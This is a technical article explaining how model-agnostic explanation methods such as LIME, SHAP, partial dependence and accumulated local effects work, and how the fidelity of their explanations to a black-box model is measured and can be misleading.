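# How faithfully model-agnostic explanations reproduce a black-box model

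## How an explanation is built from a model's inputs and outputs

Model-agnostic explanation methods describe what a trained machine-learning model does without looking inside it. The model may be a credit scorer, an image classifier or a large language model. A program sends it inputs, records the outputs, and summarizes the results in a form a person can read, most often one score for each part of the input. Such methods exist because accurate models tend to be hard to understand. A person can more or less understand a linear regression from its six coefficients, but nobody can follow the millions of multiplications behind a single neural network prediction.

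The partial dependence curve, the oldest of the well-known methods, dates from 2001. Accumulated local effects and LIME both appeared in 2016, and SHAP followed in 2017. Some of these methods describe a single prediction and others a whole dataset, but they share most of their components.

### Access, features and masks

Black-box access to a model means only being able to send it inputs and read its outputs, as when someone uses a language model through a company's website. White-box access means being able to read and change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output) and its gradients (how fast the output changes as one of those quantities changes). A method is model-agnostic if it needs only black-box access, so it works on any kind of model. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on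 interpretable machine learning, Molnar describes all such methods as one routine of sampling data, changing it, collecting the model's predictions on the changed data, and aggregating the results. Model-specific methods instead examine the model's internals, for instance to find which images make a given neuron respond most.

The routine needs a unit to change, and the model's own inputs are often a poor choice. An image classifier receives three colour values per pixel, and a text classifier may receive long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore separate the model's inputs from the interpretable features used in the explanation: words in a text, columns in a table, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels (super-pixels) in an image.

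A mask is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per interpretable feature. A one keeps the feature and a zero removes it. If a program cuts a photograph into 11 patches, there are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible masks, and the all-ones mask leaves the photograph unchanged.

Removing a feature can be difficult because most models accept only complete inputs. One can delete a word from a text, but a removed part of an image has to be replaced with something, and the replacement can change the model's prediction. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) use a photograph that a neural network classifies as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. When they painted all but one of the image's patches, each in its own average colour, the network still classified it as an Eskimo dog, at 77%. When they painted the same patches black, the top prediction became Siberian husky, at 59%, followed by chihuahua at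 17%.

Tables raise the same difficulty, since a person cannot have no age. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common meanings of an "absent" feature:

- Put in one fixed reference value, such as zero or the average, and query the model once.
- Put in values from many reference records, query the model on each, and average the outputs. This is the marginal (or interventional) version.
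- Average the model's output only over records that agree with the features still present. This is the conditional version.

Suppose the known feature is an age of 20 and education is absent. The marginal version will sometimes pair that age with a doctorate, because it draws education from anybody's record. The conditional version draws education from the distribution among 20-year-olds, but that distribution has to be estimated. The two versions agree only when the features are statistically independent. A 20-year-old with a doctorate is an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike any the model was trained on or will receive in use, and masking produces many of these.

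Write $z$ for a mask, $M$ for the number of interpretable features, and $h(z)$ for the complete input that the mask and the chosen filling produce. The model's output on it is $f(h(z))$. An additive explanation is a formula of the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i ,$$

that is, a baseline plus one separate contribution for every feature that is present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, pointed out that six existing methods, LIME among them, all produce explanations of exactly this form. They differ in how they choose the $\phi$'s.

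The function $g$ is itself a small model. A simple model that imitates a complex model's outputs is called a surrogate. A local surrogate imitates the complex model only near one input, while a global surrogate is meant to imitate it everywhere.

### Two words and four scores

An invented sentiment model scores short product reviews, with positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for complaint. In the review "never fails", the two words are the interpretable features, and removing a word means deleting it. Each word can be kept or deleted, which makes four masks, so four queries give everything that black-box access can reveal about this phrase.

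| Words present | Model's score |
| --- | --- |
| neither | 0 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −1 |
| "never" and "fails" | +2 |

The words "never" and "fails" each lower the sentiment model's score on their own, but together they raise it. This is sensible because "fails" is a complaint and "never" alone sounds like one, while "never fails" is praise. An interaction is the part of the output that depends on the words jointly and cannot be split into a separate contribution from each.

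There are at least three defensible ways to explain "never fails" with one number per word, each based on a different rule for choosing the numbers.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a linear model, called a local surrogate, to the black-box model's outputs on masked copies of the input.

The first step is to draw masks at random. In the original version, a program draws each mask by picking how many features to keep and then which ones. It then turns the mask into a complete input and queries the model, using the same procedure for any type of model. After 5,000 rounds, for example, it has a table of 5,000 masks and the model's output for each.

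Next, every row of the table gets a weight according to how close the masked input is to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use the kernel

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, h(z))^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images) and the width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight dies away. The implementation that Sokol and Flach describe measures the distance between the masks themselves, takes the square root of the exponential, and sets the width to 0.25 by default. With their 11-patch photograph and cosine distance, a copy that keeps ten patches gets a weight of about 0.98, a copy that keeps five gets 0.43, and a copy that keeps a single patch gets 0.02. "Local" in LIME means this weighting, and so it means mostly intact copies of the input.

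The last step is to fit the surrogate. The general objective is

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(h(z)) - g(z)\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $G$ is a family of simple models, $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared error between the surrogate and the model, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In the original paper, $G$ contains linear models, and $\Omega$ is infinite for any model with more than $K$ non-zero weights, so an explanation uses at most $K$ features. Finding the exact solution is intractable, so the program first selects $K$ features with the lasso (a regression with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero), then fits their weights by ordinary least squares. These weights are the explanation shown to the reader. On a laptop, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random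 forest from 5,000 samples took under three seconds. Explaining one from the Inception image network took about ten minutes, nearly all of it spent querying the network.

In one of the paper's examples, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME attributed the prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

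"Never fails" has only four masks, so there is no need to sample. The original paper writes the linear model without a baseline term, but the arithmetic here includes one to match the additive form above. If all four rows count equally, least squares gives a baseline of −1 and a weight of +1 for each word. If the kernel is narrow enough that the empty phrase counts for almost nothing, only three rows are left to match, and a baseline of −4 with a weight of +3 for each word matches all three. The +3 is the amount the score drops, from +2 to −1, when either word is deleted from the full phrase.

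So the kernel width alone moves the answer from +1 to +3. Both numbers are correct least-squares solutions, to slightly different problems.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Let the players arrive one at a time, note how much the team's winnings change at each arrival, and average every player's changes over all possible orders of arrival. For explanations, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. With $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

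$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $M$ features. The bracket is the change when $i$ joins the features already there, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

With two words there are two orders. Let "never" come first: the score goes from 0 to −1, a change of −1. Then "fails" arrives and the score goes from −1 to +2, a change of +3. In the other order "fails" takes the −1 and "never" takes the +3. Each word therefore gets

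$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(+3) = +1 .$$

Both words get a positive score, although each lowers the model's output on its own. The Shapley value averages a word's effect over contexts, and in this model each word raises the output more in one context than it lowers it in the other.

The baseline $\phi_0$, the score with nothing present, is 0, and $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$, which is the model's score for the whole phrase. The sum must always equal the model's output for the input being explained, a requirement Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They add two more requirements. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. Their main theorem is that, for a given definition of "absent", only one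 additive explanation satisfies all three requirements, and its scores are the Shapley values.

*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) identifies local accuracy as the property that distinguishes SHAP from the original form of LIME. In the example, the equal-weight LIME fit is not locally accurate, because it gives the full phrase $-1 + 1 + 1 = +1$, while the model gives +2.

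SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies Shapley values to models trained on data. Lundberg and Lee's version uses the conditional meaning of absence, so $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$, and $\phi_0$ is the model's average output. If a credit model's average output is 0.3 and its output for one applicant is 0.8, that applicant's SHAP values add up to 0.5. Since conditional expectations are hard to estimate, practical versions usually assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional meaning into the marginal one.

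Cost is the other obstacle. The formula runs over every subset of features, so a 30-word review needs more than a billion values of $v$. One remedy is to sample the subsets or orders. Another is Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee derived by asking which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The answer is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)},$$

with $|z|$ for the number of features kept, and no complexity penalty. The weight is infinite for the full mask and the empty one, which forces the explanation to be exact in those two places. In between it is symmetric. With 11 patches, a copy that keeps one patch and a copy that keeps ten both weigh about 0.09, and a copy that keeps five weighs 0.0007. LIME's kernel all but ignores the nearly empty copies, whereas Kernel SHAP gives them the same weight as the nearly complete ones. Run on "never fails", the two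 infinite weights fix the baseline at 0 and the sum of the two scores at 2, and the two remaining rows, which are mirror images, split that sum evenly.

Kernel SHAP needs only black-box access. The paper that introduced it also gives faster versions for particular model types. These versions need white-box access because they use the coefficients of a linear model or the layers of a neural network.

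### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

LIME and SHAP produce a few numbers about one input. Partial dependence, an older approach for tables, produces a curve for each column that describes the whole dataset. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) credits it to *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001), a paper mainly about gradient boosting (building a strong model out of many small ones in sequence).

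Apley's larger example is a model fitted to US census records of 30,162 people, with 12 columns, that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. To get the partial dependence of that model on age at the value 40, write 40 into the age column of every record, leave the other columns as they are, query the model on all 30,162 altered records, and average. Repeat for other ages and join the points. For a feature $j$ and a value $v$ the estimate is

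$$\hat f_{j}^{\,PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(v,\; x_{i,\setminus j}\bigr),$$

where $x_{i,\setminus j}$ stands for everything in record $i$ except feature $j$. This is the marginal kind of absence again, applied to all the features but one.

Apley proposed a different method because the altered records include people who do not exist. His example has two columns that nearly always hold almost the same value. Partial dependence finds the effect of the first column at 0.3 by pairing 0.3 with every value of the second column in the data, even though the second column is always close to 0.3 in real records where the first is 0.3. Averaging the model's output only over records whose first column is near 0.3 avoids these unrealistic pairs, but it mixes the effects of the two columns. If the model is $x_1 + x_2^2$, the resulting curve for $x_1$ shows $x_1$ plus the average of $x_2^2$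 among those records, and that average also changes with $x_1$.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems by averaging differences in place of levels. Cut the range of feature $j$ into $K$ intervals with boundaries $b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_K$, placed so that each interval holds about the same number of records. Take the records that fall in interval $k$. For each, query the model twice, once with feature $j$ at the upper boundary and once with it at the lower boundary, and subtract. Average these differences within the interval, then add up the averages from the bottom of the range to the value of interest:

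$$\tilde f_{j}^{\,ALE}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k} \bigl[f(b_k,\, x_{i,\setminus j}) - f(b_{k-1},\, x_{i,\setminus j})\bigr],$$

where $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$ and $n_k$ is the number of records in interval $k$. Subtracting a constant then gives the curve a mean of zero. For $x_1 + x_2^2$ every difference is just $b_k - b_{k-1}$, because the $x_2^2$ appears in both queries and cancels, and the accumulated curve is a straight line in $x_1$, as it should be. No record moves further than the edges of its own interval, so the model rarely has to answer about impossible people.

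ALE also needs fewer queries than partial dependence. It takes two per record however fine the intervals are, which is 60,324 per column for the census data. Partial dependence on a grid of 50 values takes 50 per record, or about 1.5 million per column.

Partial dependence also works on the two-word model if we assume a dataset in which the four phrases are equally common. The average score is $(0 - 1)/2 = -0.5$ without "never" and $(-1 + 2)/2 = +0.5$ with it, so the effect of adding the word is again +1.

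### From many local explanations to one global account

A set of curves already describes how a model behaves in general, but a LIME or SHAP explanation covers only one input. Several methods build a global explanation from these single-input explanations.

The simplest way to give an overview of a model from local explanations is to select which ones to show. SP-LIME, from the original LIME paper, assumes that a person will look at only a small number $B$ of explanations. It arranges the explanations of many inputs in a matrix, with one row per input and one column per feature, and defines each feature's importance as the square root of the sum of the absolute weights in its column. It then picks inputs one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from features not already shown. This greedy method guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best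 possible coverage, meaning the total importance of the features shown. The output is still a small set of local explanations, from which the reader has to generalise to the whole model.

Other methods merge the explanations themselves. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes a bottom-up method that explains every example with a local rule, groups similar rules in a tree of clusters, and cuts the tree where the resulting set of rules best balances fidelity to the model against the number and length of the rules. GlocalX, described in *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023), also merges similar local explanations in a hierarchy. The soccer paper itself aims to explain a model's behaviour on a group of observations, a level between local and global. It distinguishes three approaches: explaining first and then aggregating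 the explanations, aggregating the model's predictions for the group, and training a new model on the group's data and explaining that.

For tables one can go further and turn the scores into curves. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, do this for SHAP and LIME so as to compare them with partial dependence and ALE on equal terms. They collect the scores that a column received across many records and plot each score against the value the column had in that record. They sort the records into 20 bins by value, average the scores in each bin, and connect the averages with straight lines. LIME on a table usually returns slopes, so they first multiply each slope by the distance between the record's value and the column's mean, which gives a contribution comparable to a Shapley value. With a curve for every column, the global account is a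 sum:

$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j} c_j(x_j).$$

The model's output for a new record is predicted by adding one value from each curve to a constant, $\alpha_0$, which sets the overall level. Only $\alpha_0$ is fitted to the model's outputs.

SP-LIME depends on each column meaning the same thing in every record. An age column meets this requirement, but image patches don't, because patch 3 of one photograph has no relation to patch 3 of the next. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues note that SP-LIME would need features that are comparable across pictures, such as colour histograms, instead of patches.

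### Global surrogates

Another approach skips local explanations and trains a simple model on the complex one's outputs. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, written for insurers who price car policies, describes three steps. The modeller first trains the black-box model, then runs it on a second dataset and keeps its predictions. Finally, the modeller trains an interpretable model on that second dataset, using the black box's predictions as the target instead of real outcomes. The second dataset therefore doesn't need labels.

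The interpretable model can be a small decision tree, which a person reads as a flow chart, or an additive model. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) uses distillation, which means training one model to copy another, to build a surrogate that consists of one curve per feature. It presents the curves as a complement to local explanations. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) warns that if the relation between features and predictions is complicated, a global surrogate simple enough to read may leave out the subtleties that somebody checking the black box most needs to see.

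A distilled additive surrogate and the sum of curves above can look identical, but only the distilled curves are trained to match the model as closely as additive curves can. The curves from SHAP or partial dependence are added up without further adjustment. According to Selbæk and Hammer, distillation shows what an additive model can do, while the summed curves show how much of that a given explanation achieves.

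For the two-word model, a decision tree that splits on "never" and then on "fails" has four leaves, so it can reproduce all four of the model's scores. An additive surrogate has only three parameters to fit those scores. The table below sums each additive explanation of "never fails" row by row and shows the totals beside the model's scores. Summing the partial dependence curves, centered on the average score of 0, gives the same column as the equal-weight fit.

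| Words present | Model | Shapley values (0, +1, +1) | LIME, equal weights (−1, +1, +1) | LIME, narrow kernel (−4, +3, +3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| "never" | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| "fails" | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| both | +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 |

Each column follows correctly from its own rule, but no two columns agree. Selbæk and Hammer argue that an explanation of how features drive a model's predictions implies a claim anyone can check, that one could use the explanation to predict what the model will do. This raises the question of whether the separate contributions, when combined, can reproduce the model. This example has only two words and four scores, and a sum of separate contributions may fit a model with thousands of features better than it fits this one, or much worse.

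## What fidelity means and how it is measured

We can test whether separate contributions reproduce a model by comparing two functions, the model $f$ and the explanation's formula $g$. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how closely the outputs of $g$ match those of $f$ on a stated set of inputs. A fidelity of 0.9 means very little unless the inputs and their weights are also reported.

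### R² and the choice of inputs

The easiest measure to read is R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the explanation reproduces:

$$R^2(f,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[(f(z)-g(z))^2\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl(f(z)\bigr)} .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs. The numerator is the explanation's mean squared error, and the denominator is the error from always guessing the model's average output. A perfect match gives 1, guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

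For "never fails", the model's four scores are 0, −1, −1 and +2. They average 0, and their squares add up to 6. The equal-weight LIME fit predicts −1, 0, 0 and +1, so it is off by 1 on every row. Its squared errors add up to 4, which gives R² = 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. No additive formula can have a higher R² on these four rows, because the least-squares fit minimizes the squared error.

The Shapley values, read as a linear model with a constant of 0, predict 0, +1, +1 and +2. They are exact on the full phrase and the empty one but miss each single word by 2, so the squared errors add up to 8 and R² = −1/3. Guessing 0 every time would do better. Both explanations give each word a score of +1, so they differ only in the constant, which the Shapley rule fixes at the score of the empty phrase.

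The results above assume that the four masks have equal weight. The next table repeats the calculation for two other sets of inputs, one without the empty phrase and one in which the two words are either both present or both absent.

| Inputs that count, equally weighted | LIME, equal weights (−1, +1, +1) | Shapley values (0, +1, +1) | LIME, narrow kernel (−4, +3, +3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all four masks | 1/3 | −1/3 | −5/3 |
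| the three non-empty masks | 1/2 | −1/3 | 1 |
| only "neither" and "both" | 0 | 1 | −7 |

Each explanation ranks first in one row. The narrow-kernel fit is perfect in the second row and very poor in the third, although the model and the three numbers are the same in both.

In practice, $\mathcal{D}$ is usually made up of small random changes around one input, random masks of that input, or real records that the model didn't see in training. These choices can disagree just as badly. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on two interlocking crescents of points and explained three of its predictions with LIME. They kept each surrogate fixed and measured how well its classifications agreed with the forest's inside larger and larger circles around the point. Agreement was clearly worse in small circles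 than in large ones, the opposite of what one would want from a local explanation.

The cause was how the samples were drawn. For tables, the LIME implementation that Laugel and colleagues used draws samples from the whole range of the data and only afterwards gives nearby ones more weight. The three linear boundaries had similar slopes, even though the forest's own boundary ran in different directions near the three points. Tuning the kernel width raised average local fidelity on a credit dataset only from 0.67 to 0.70. It rose to 0.85 when they drew the samples around the nearest place where the forest's classification changes.

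The weighted squared error that LIME minimises is also a fidelity measure, with the kernel serving as the distribution, and *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes it as the "unfaithfulness" of the explanation. It has no natural scale. A mean squared error of 0.01 is tiny for a model whose outputs spread between 0 and 1, but if the variance of the outputs near this input is also 0.01, the explanation is no better than guessing the average. The root mean squared error that *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) computes over 50,000 synthetic samples within a set radius has the same problem. R² has the opposite weakness. Because it divides by the variance, harmless errors produce a very low R² where the model is almost flat. All of these measures are averages, so a large error on a rare input hardly changes them.

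The meaning of a fidelity score also depends on whether the test inputs resemble the ones that produced the explanation. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports LIME's fidelity as an R² on perturbed neighbours of each test case. This is a fair check of the regression, but it doesn't measure how well the surrogate would match the black box on the next real record.

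### Infidelity

One can also compare changes in output instead of the outputs themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined the infidelity of a list of scores $\phi$ for an input $x$ as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,f(x) - f(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $I$ is whatever a perturbation takes away from the input. The term $\phi^{\top} I$ is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the square bracket is the drop that really happens. Lower is better. Since the formula only contains differences, the constant disappears, and the equal-weight LIME fit and the Shapley values get the same infidelity for "never fails" although their R² differs by two thirds. A reader who wants to know the model's actual output, and not just how it moves, needs some other measure.

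Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known explanations are the best possible ones under infidelity, each for its own choice of perturbation:

- If the perturbations change one feature by a vanishingly small amount, the best scores are the gradient.
- If they set one feature at a time to zero, the best scores correspond to occlusion, meaning the drop in output when that feature disappears.
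- If they draw masks with the Kernel SHAP weights, the best scores correspond to Shapley values.

Different perturbations can give very different best scores. For a model with a single feature, $f(x) = x^2$, at $x = 3$, tiny changes give a slope of 6. Setting the feature to zero lowers the output by 9 over a distance of 3, which is a slope of 3. In "never fails", the best score for each word is 3 if only single deletions count, and 5/3 if deleting both words has the same weight as each single deletion. The choice of perturbations therefore partly determines which explanation method does best under infidelity.

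### Deletion, insertion and other tests of ranking

The most common tests for images require an explanation only to rank pixels by importance, not to predict how the model's output will change. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two such tests, deletion and insertion, along with an explanation method that scores each pixel by the model's average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, most important first, and plots the probability of the predicted class after each step. A good explanation should make the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a featureless image and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

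The results of insertion and deletion tests depend on the starting background and on what replaces the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may classify an oval region pasted onto a plain background as a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. In both tests, many of the intermediate images are unlike those the network was trained on.

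These tests use only the order of an explanation's scores, so an explanation can rank the words correctly without predicting any of the model's outputs. Deleting the words of "never fails" one at a time changes the model's output from +2 to −1 to 0, whichever word is deleted first. Every possible explanation of this phrase therefore gets the same deletion curve, including the fit with an R² of 1/3, the one with an R² of −5/3, and one that gives "never" a score of 1,000 and "fails" a score of 0.001.

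Correlation has a milder form of the same problem. One popular metric removes random groups of features and correlates the drop in the model's output with the sum of the removed features' scores. If the scores predicted every drop correctly, multiplying them all by ten would make each prediction ten times too large without changing the correlation.

Deletion and insertion also test different inputs. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion starts from the original image, so its early steps stay close to that image, while insertion starts from a blank image far from the original. Concentrated maps do well on deletion and spread-out maps do well on insertion, which is why RISE scores so well on one benchmark and that paper's own method wins the other. The early steps matter most in both tests, according to *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based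 Sensitivity Analysis* (2021). *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, and runs the test with two kinds of perturbation because the results are sensitive to such settings.

### When the metrics disagree

Differences in settings do not fully explain the disagreements. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight published metrics in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's output on each, and how to combine the judgements. The paper then builds a small model with four features, each present or absent. The model's output is 20 when all four are present, and removing one feature alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which feature is removed.

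The evaluation measured infidelity, using single-feature removals only, and two other metrics that researchers often use for text. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when only the top-ranked features are kept (lower is better). Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed (higher is better). Both use the top two features here.

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
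| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three metrics. The scores in the first row exactly match the drop in the model's output when each feature is removed alone, but when the model receives only the two features they rank highest, its output is 1 out of 20. Interactions between features produce this pattern. If the model were additive, the features' true contributions would score best on all three metrics.

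Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. A list of scores can mean "these numbers predict the change in output", "these are the features the prediction depends on", or "these features are enough to get the prediction", and someone has to choose the intended meaning before testing the explanation. That seems right, and in some cases the intended meaning settles which measure to use. When a US lender refuses a loan, the law requires a notice with the principal reasons. A short list of reasons predicts no particular output, so R² would be an odd way to grade it. R² on a stated set of inputs is the natural measure of how much of a model's behaviour an explanation can reproduce, and the ranking tests don't measure this.

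Agreement among several metrics is weaker evidence than it looks, because an evaluator who picks similar metrics can easily get consistent results. In a large comparison of explanation methods for images and other data, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics that work in similar ways, such as by removing or adding pixels step by step or by correlating scores with outputs, tend to rank the methods similarly. Metrics designed to fix the faults of these gave notably different rankings.

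### Mechanism, plausibility and stability

None of these measures tests mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the explanation describes the computation inside the model. *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between external fidelity (the outputs agree) and internal fidelity (the explanation matches the decision process). One of its tests uses a decision tree, whose decision process is visible. The tree labels a patient diabetic because her glucose is under 127.5 and she has had more than five pregnancies, so the features it used for her are glucose and pregnancies. Recall is the share of these features that the explanation found, and precision is the share of the features it named that the tree used.

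Velmurugan and colleagues acknowledge that a good result on a simple tree does not carry over to a complicated black box. For complicated models, they instead change the features that the explanation ranks highly and observe the output. They class this as a test of internal fidelity, but it examines only outputs, and different computations can produce the same outputs. For example, a lookup table with four rows gives each of the four phrases the same score as the formula "−1 for *never*, −1 for *fails*, +4 for both together" does.

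Plausibility, meaning whether an explanation looks right to people, is separate from fidelity. Before RISE, researchers often graded image explanations by checking whether the highlighted region fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, so an explanation that correctly highlights the road would score worse. An explanation can also look right without being faithful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test that replaces a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Some methods still produce sensible-looking maps when the network no longer computes anything useful, because their maps mostly trace the outlines in the picture. Even agreement with expert knowledge is no guide to fidelity, since a model may have learned something false. For example, LIME's finding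 that a model treated the words "Posting" and "Host" as signs of an atheist message was informative because it looked so wrong.

Stability is whether repeated runs, or nearly identical inputs, give the same explanation. LIME draws random masks, so two runs on one input can return different features. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores stability separately from fidelity, which is necessary because a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. Yeh and colleagues measure the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly, and a constant explanation that ignores the model scores best on this measure. They also show that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs, in moderation, can both make it more stable and lower its infidelity.

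### Matching the model and matching the data

A surrogate with high fidelity is also not necessarily accurate on the task, because it copies the model's mistakes too. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures how much fidelity and accuracy can differ. It defines the linearity score $\lambda$ of a neural network as the R² between the network's outputs and those of the best linear surrogate. On each dataset, it compares the network, the linear surrogate, and a baseline linear regression fitted to the real data.

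The first dataset, a sanity check, is the curve $y = x\sin x$ plus a little noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network fits it with an R² of 0.98. No straight line fits this curve well, so $\lambda$ is −0.01 and both linear models also fit the data poorly.

The second dataset contains medical insurance costs. Here $\lambda$ is 0.92, meaning the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's outputs, and most people would call it faithful. But it predicts the real costs less accurately than plain regression does: its R² is 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the regression baseline and 0.87 for the network.

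Least squares makes the baseline the best linear model of the data it trains on, so a linear surrogate can't beat it on those records, however well it copies the network. The network's advantage must lie in the non-linear part of what it learned, which a linear surrogate leaves out. The size of the gap between the baseline and the surrogate is more surprising than its direction. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits and every score came from the same records, these figures would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. That is hard to believe, so some of the gap probably comes from the way the surrogate was fitted or from a split between training and test records, though the lesson about fidelity doesn't depend on the explanation.

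The third dataset, California house prices, adds a change in the inputs. Eshbaugh trained the network on homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested it on the poorest and richest tenths as well. Fidelity, measured by $\lambda$, fell to about 0.29 among the poorest but was nearly the same in the middle and among the richest, at about 0.65. Yet the surrogate's typical error on real prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle and 0.086 smaller among the richest. The network had become unreliable on incomes outside its training data, and the cruder surrogate happened to extrapolate better, but $\lambda$ did not reflect this.

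### What tests of LIME and SHAP have found

In *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, Amparore and colleagues (2021) used LEAF, a software framework for evaluating local linear explanations, in an early systematic test of the two most popular methods on tabular data. LEAF measures local fidelity as the agreement between the surrogate's and the model's classifications of many artificial neighbours of the input. It also measures local concordance, which is one minus the gap between the surrogate's and the model's outputs on the input itself when the surrogate uses only the $K$ features shown to the user.

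In the worked example, a random forest uses ten personality traits to predict whether someone is a frequent caffeine user, and gives one person a score of 0.72. When the explanations show four features, LIME has a local fidelity of 0.762 and SHAP only 0.375, but SHAP has the higher concordance, at 0.949 compared with 0.78 for LIME. SHAP guarantees an exact sum only over the full list of features. Here its top four add up to 0.67 instead of 0.72, so the shortened list loses the property that defines Shapley values.

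Neither result is strong evidence about which method is better. Unlike SHAP, LIME fits its surrogate to the same kind of neighbourhood that the fidelity score uses, so the score may be biased toward LIME, as Amparore and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison between types of model is more useful. They tested six types of classifier on the caffeine data and got high local fidelity only for linear and logistic models and, with LIME, for random forests. For a small neural network and a support vector machine (a classifier that can draw strongly curved boundaries), fidelity was very poor with both methods, and showing more features made little difference. Repeated SHAP runs agreed perfectly on this dataset but not on three others with 15, 30 and 279 features, because above about 11 features the software samples subsets of features instead of trying them all.

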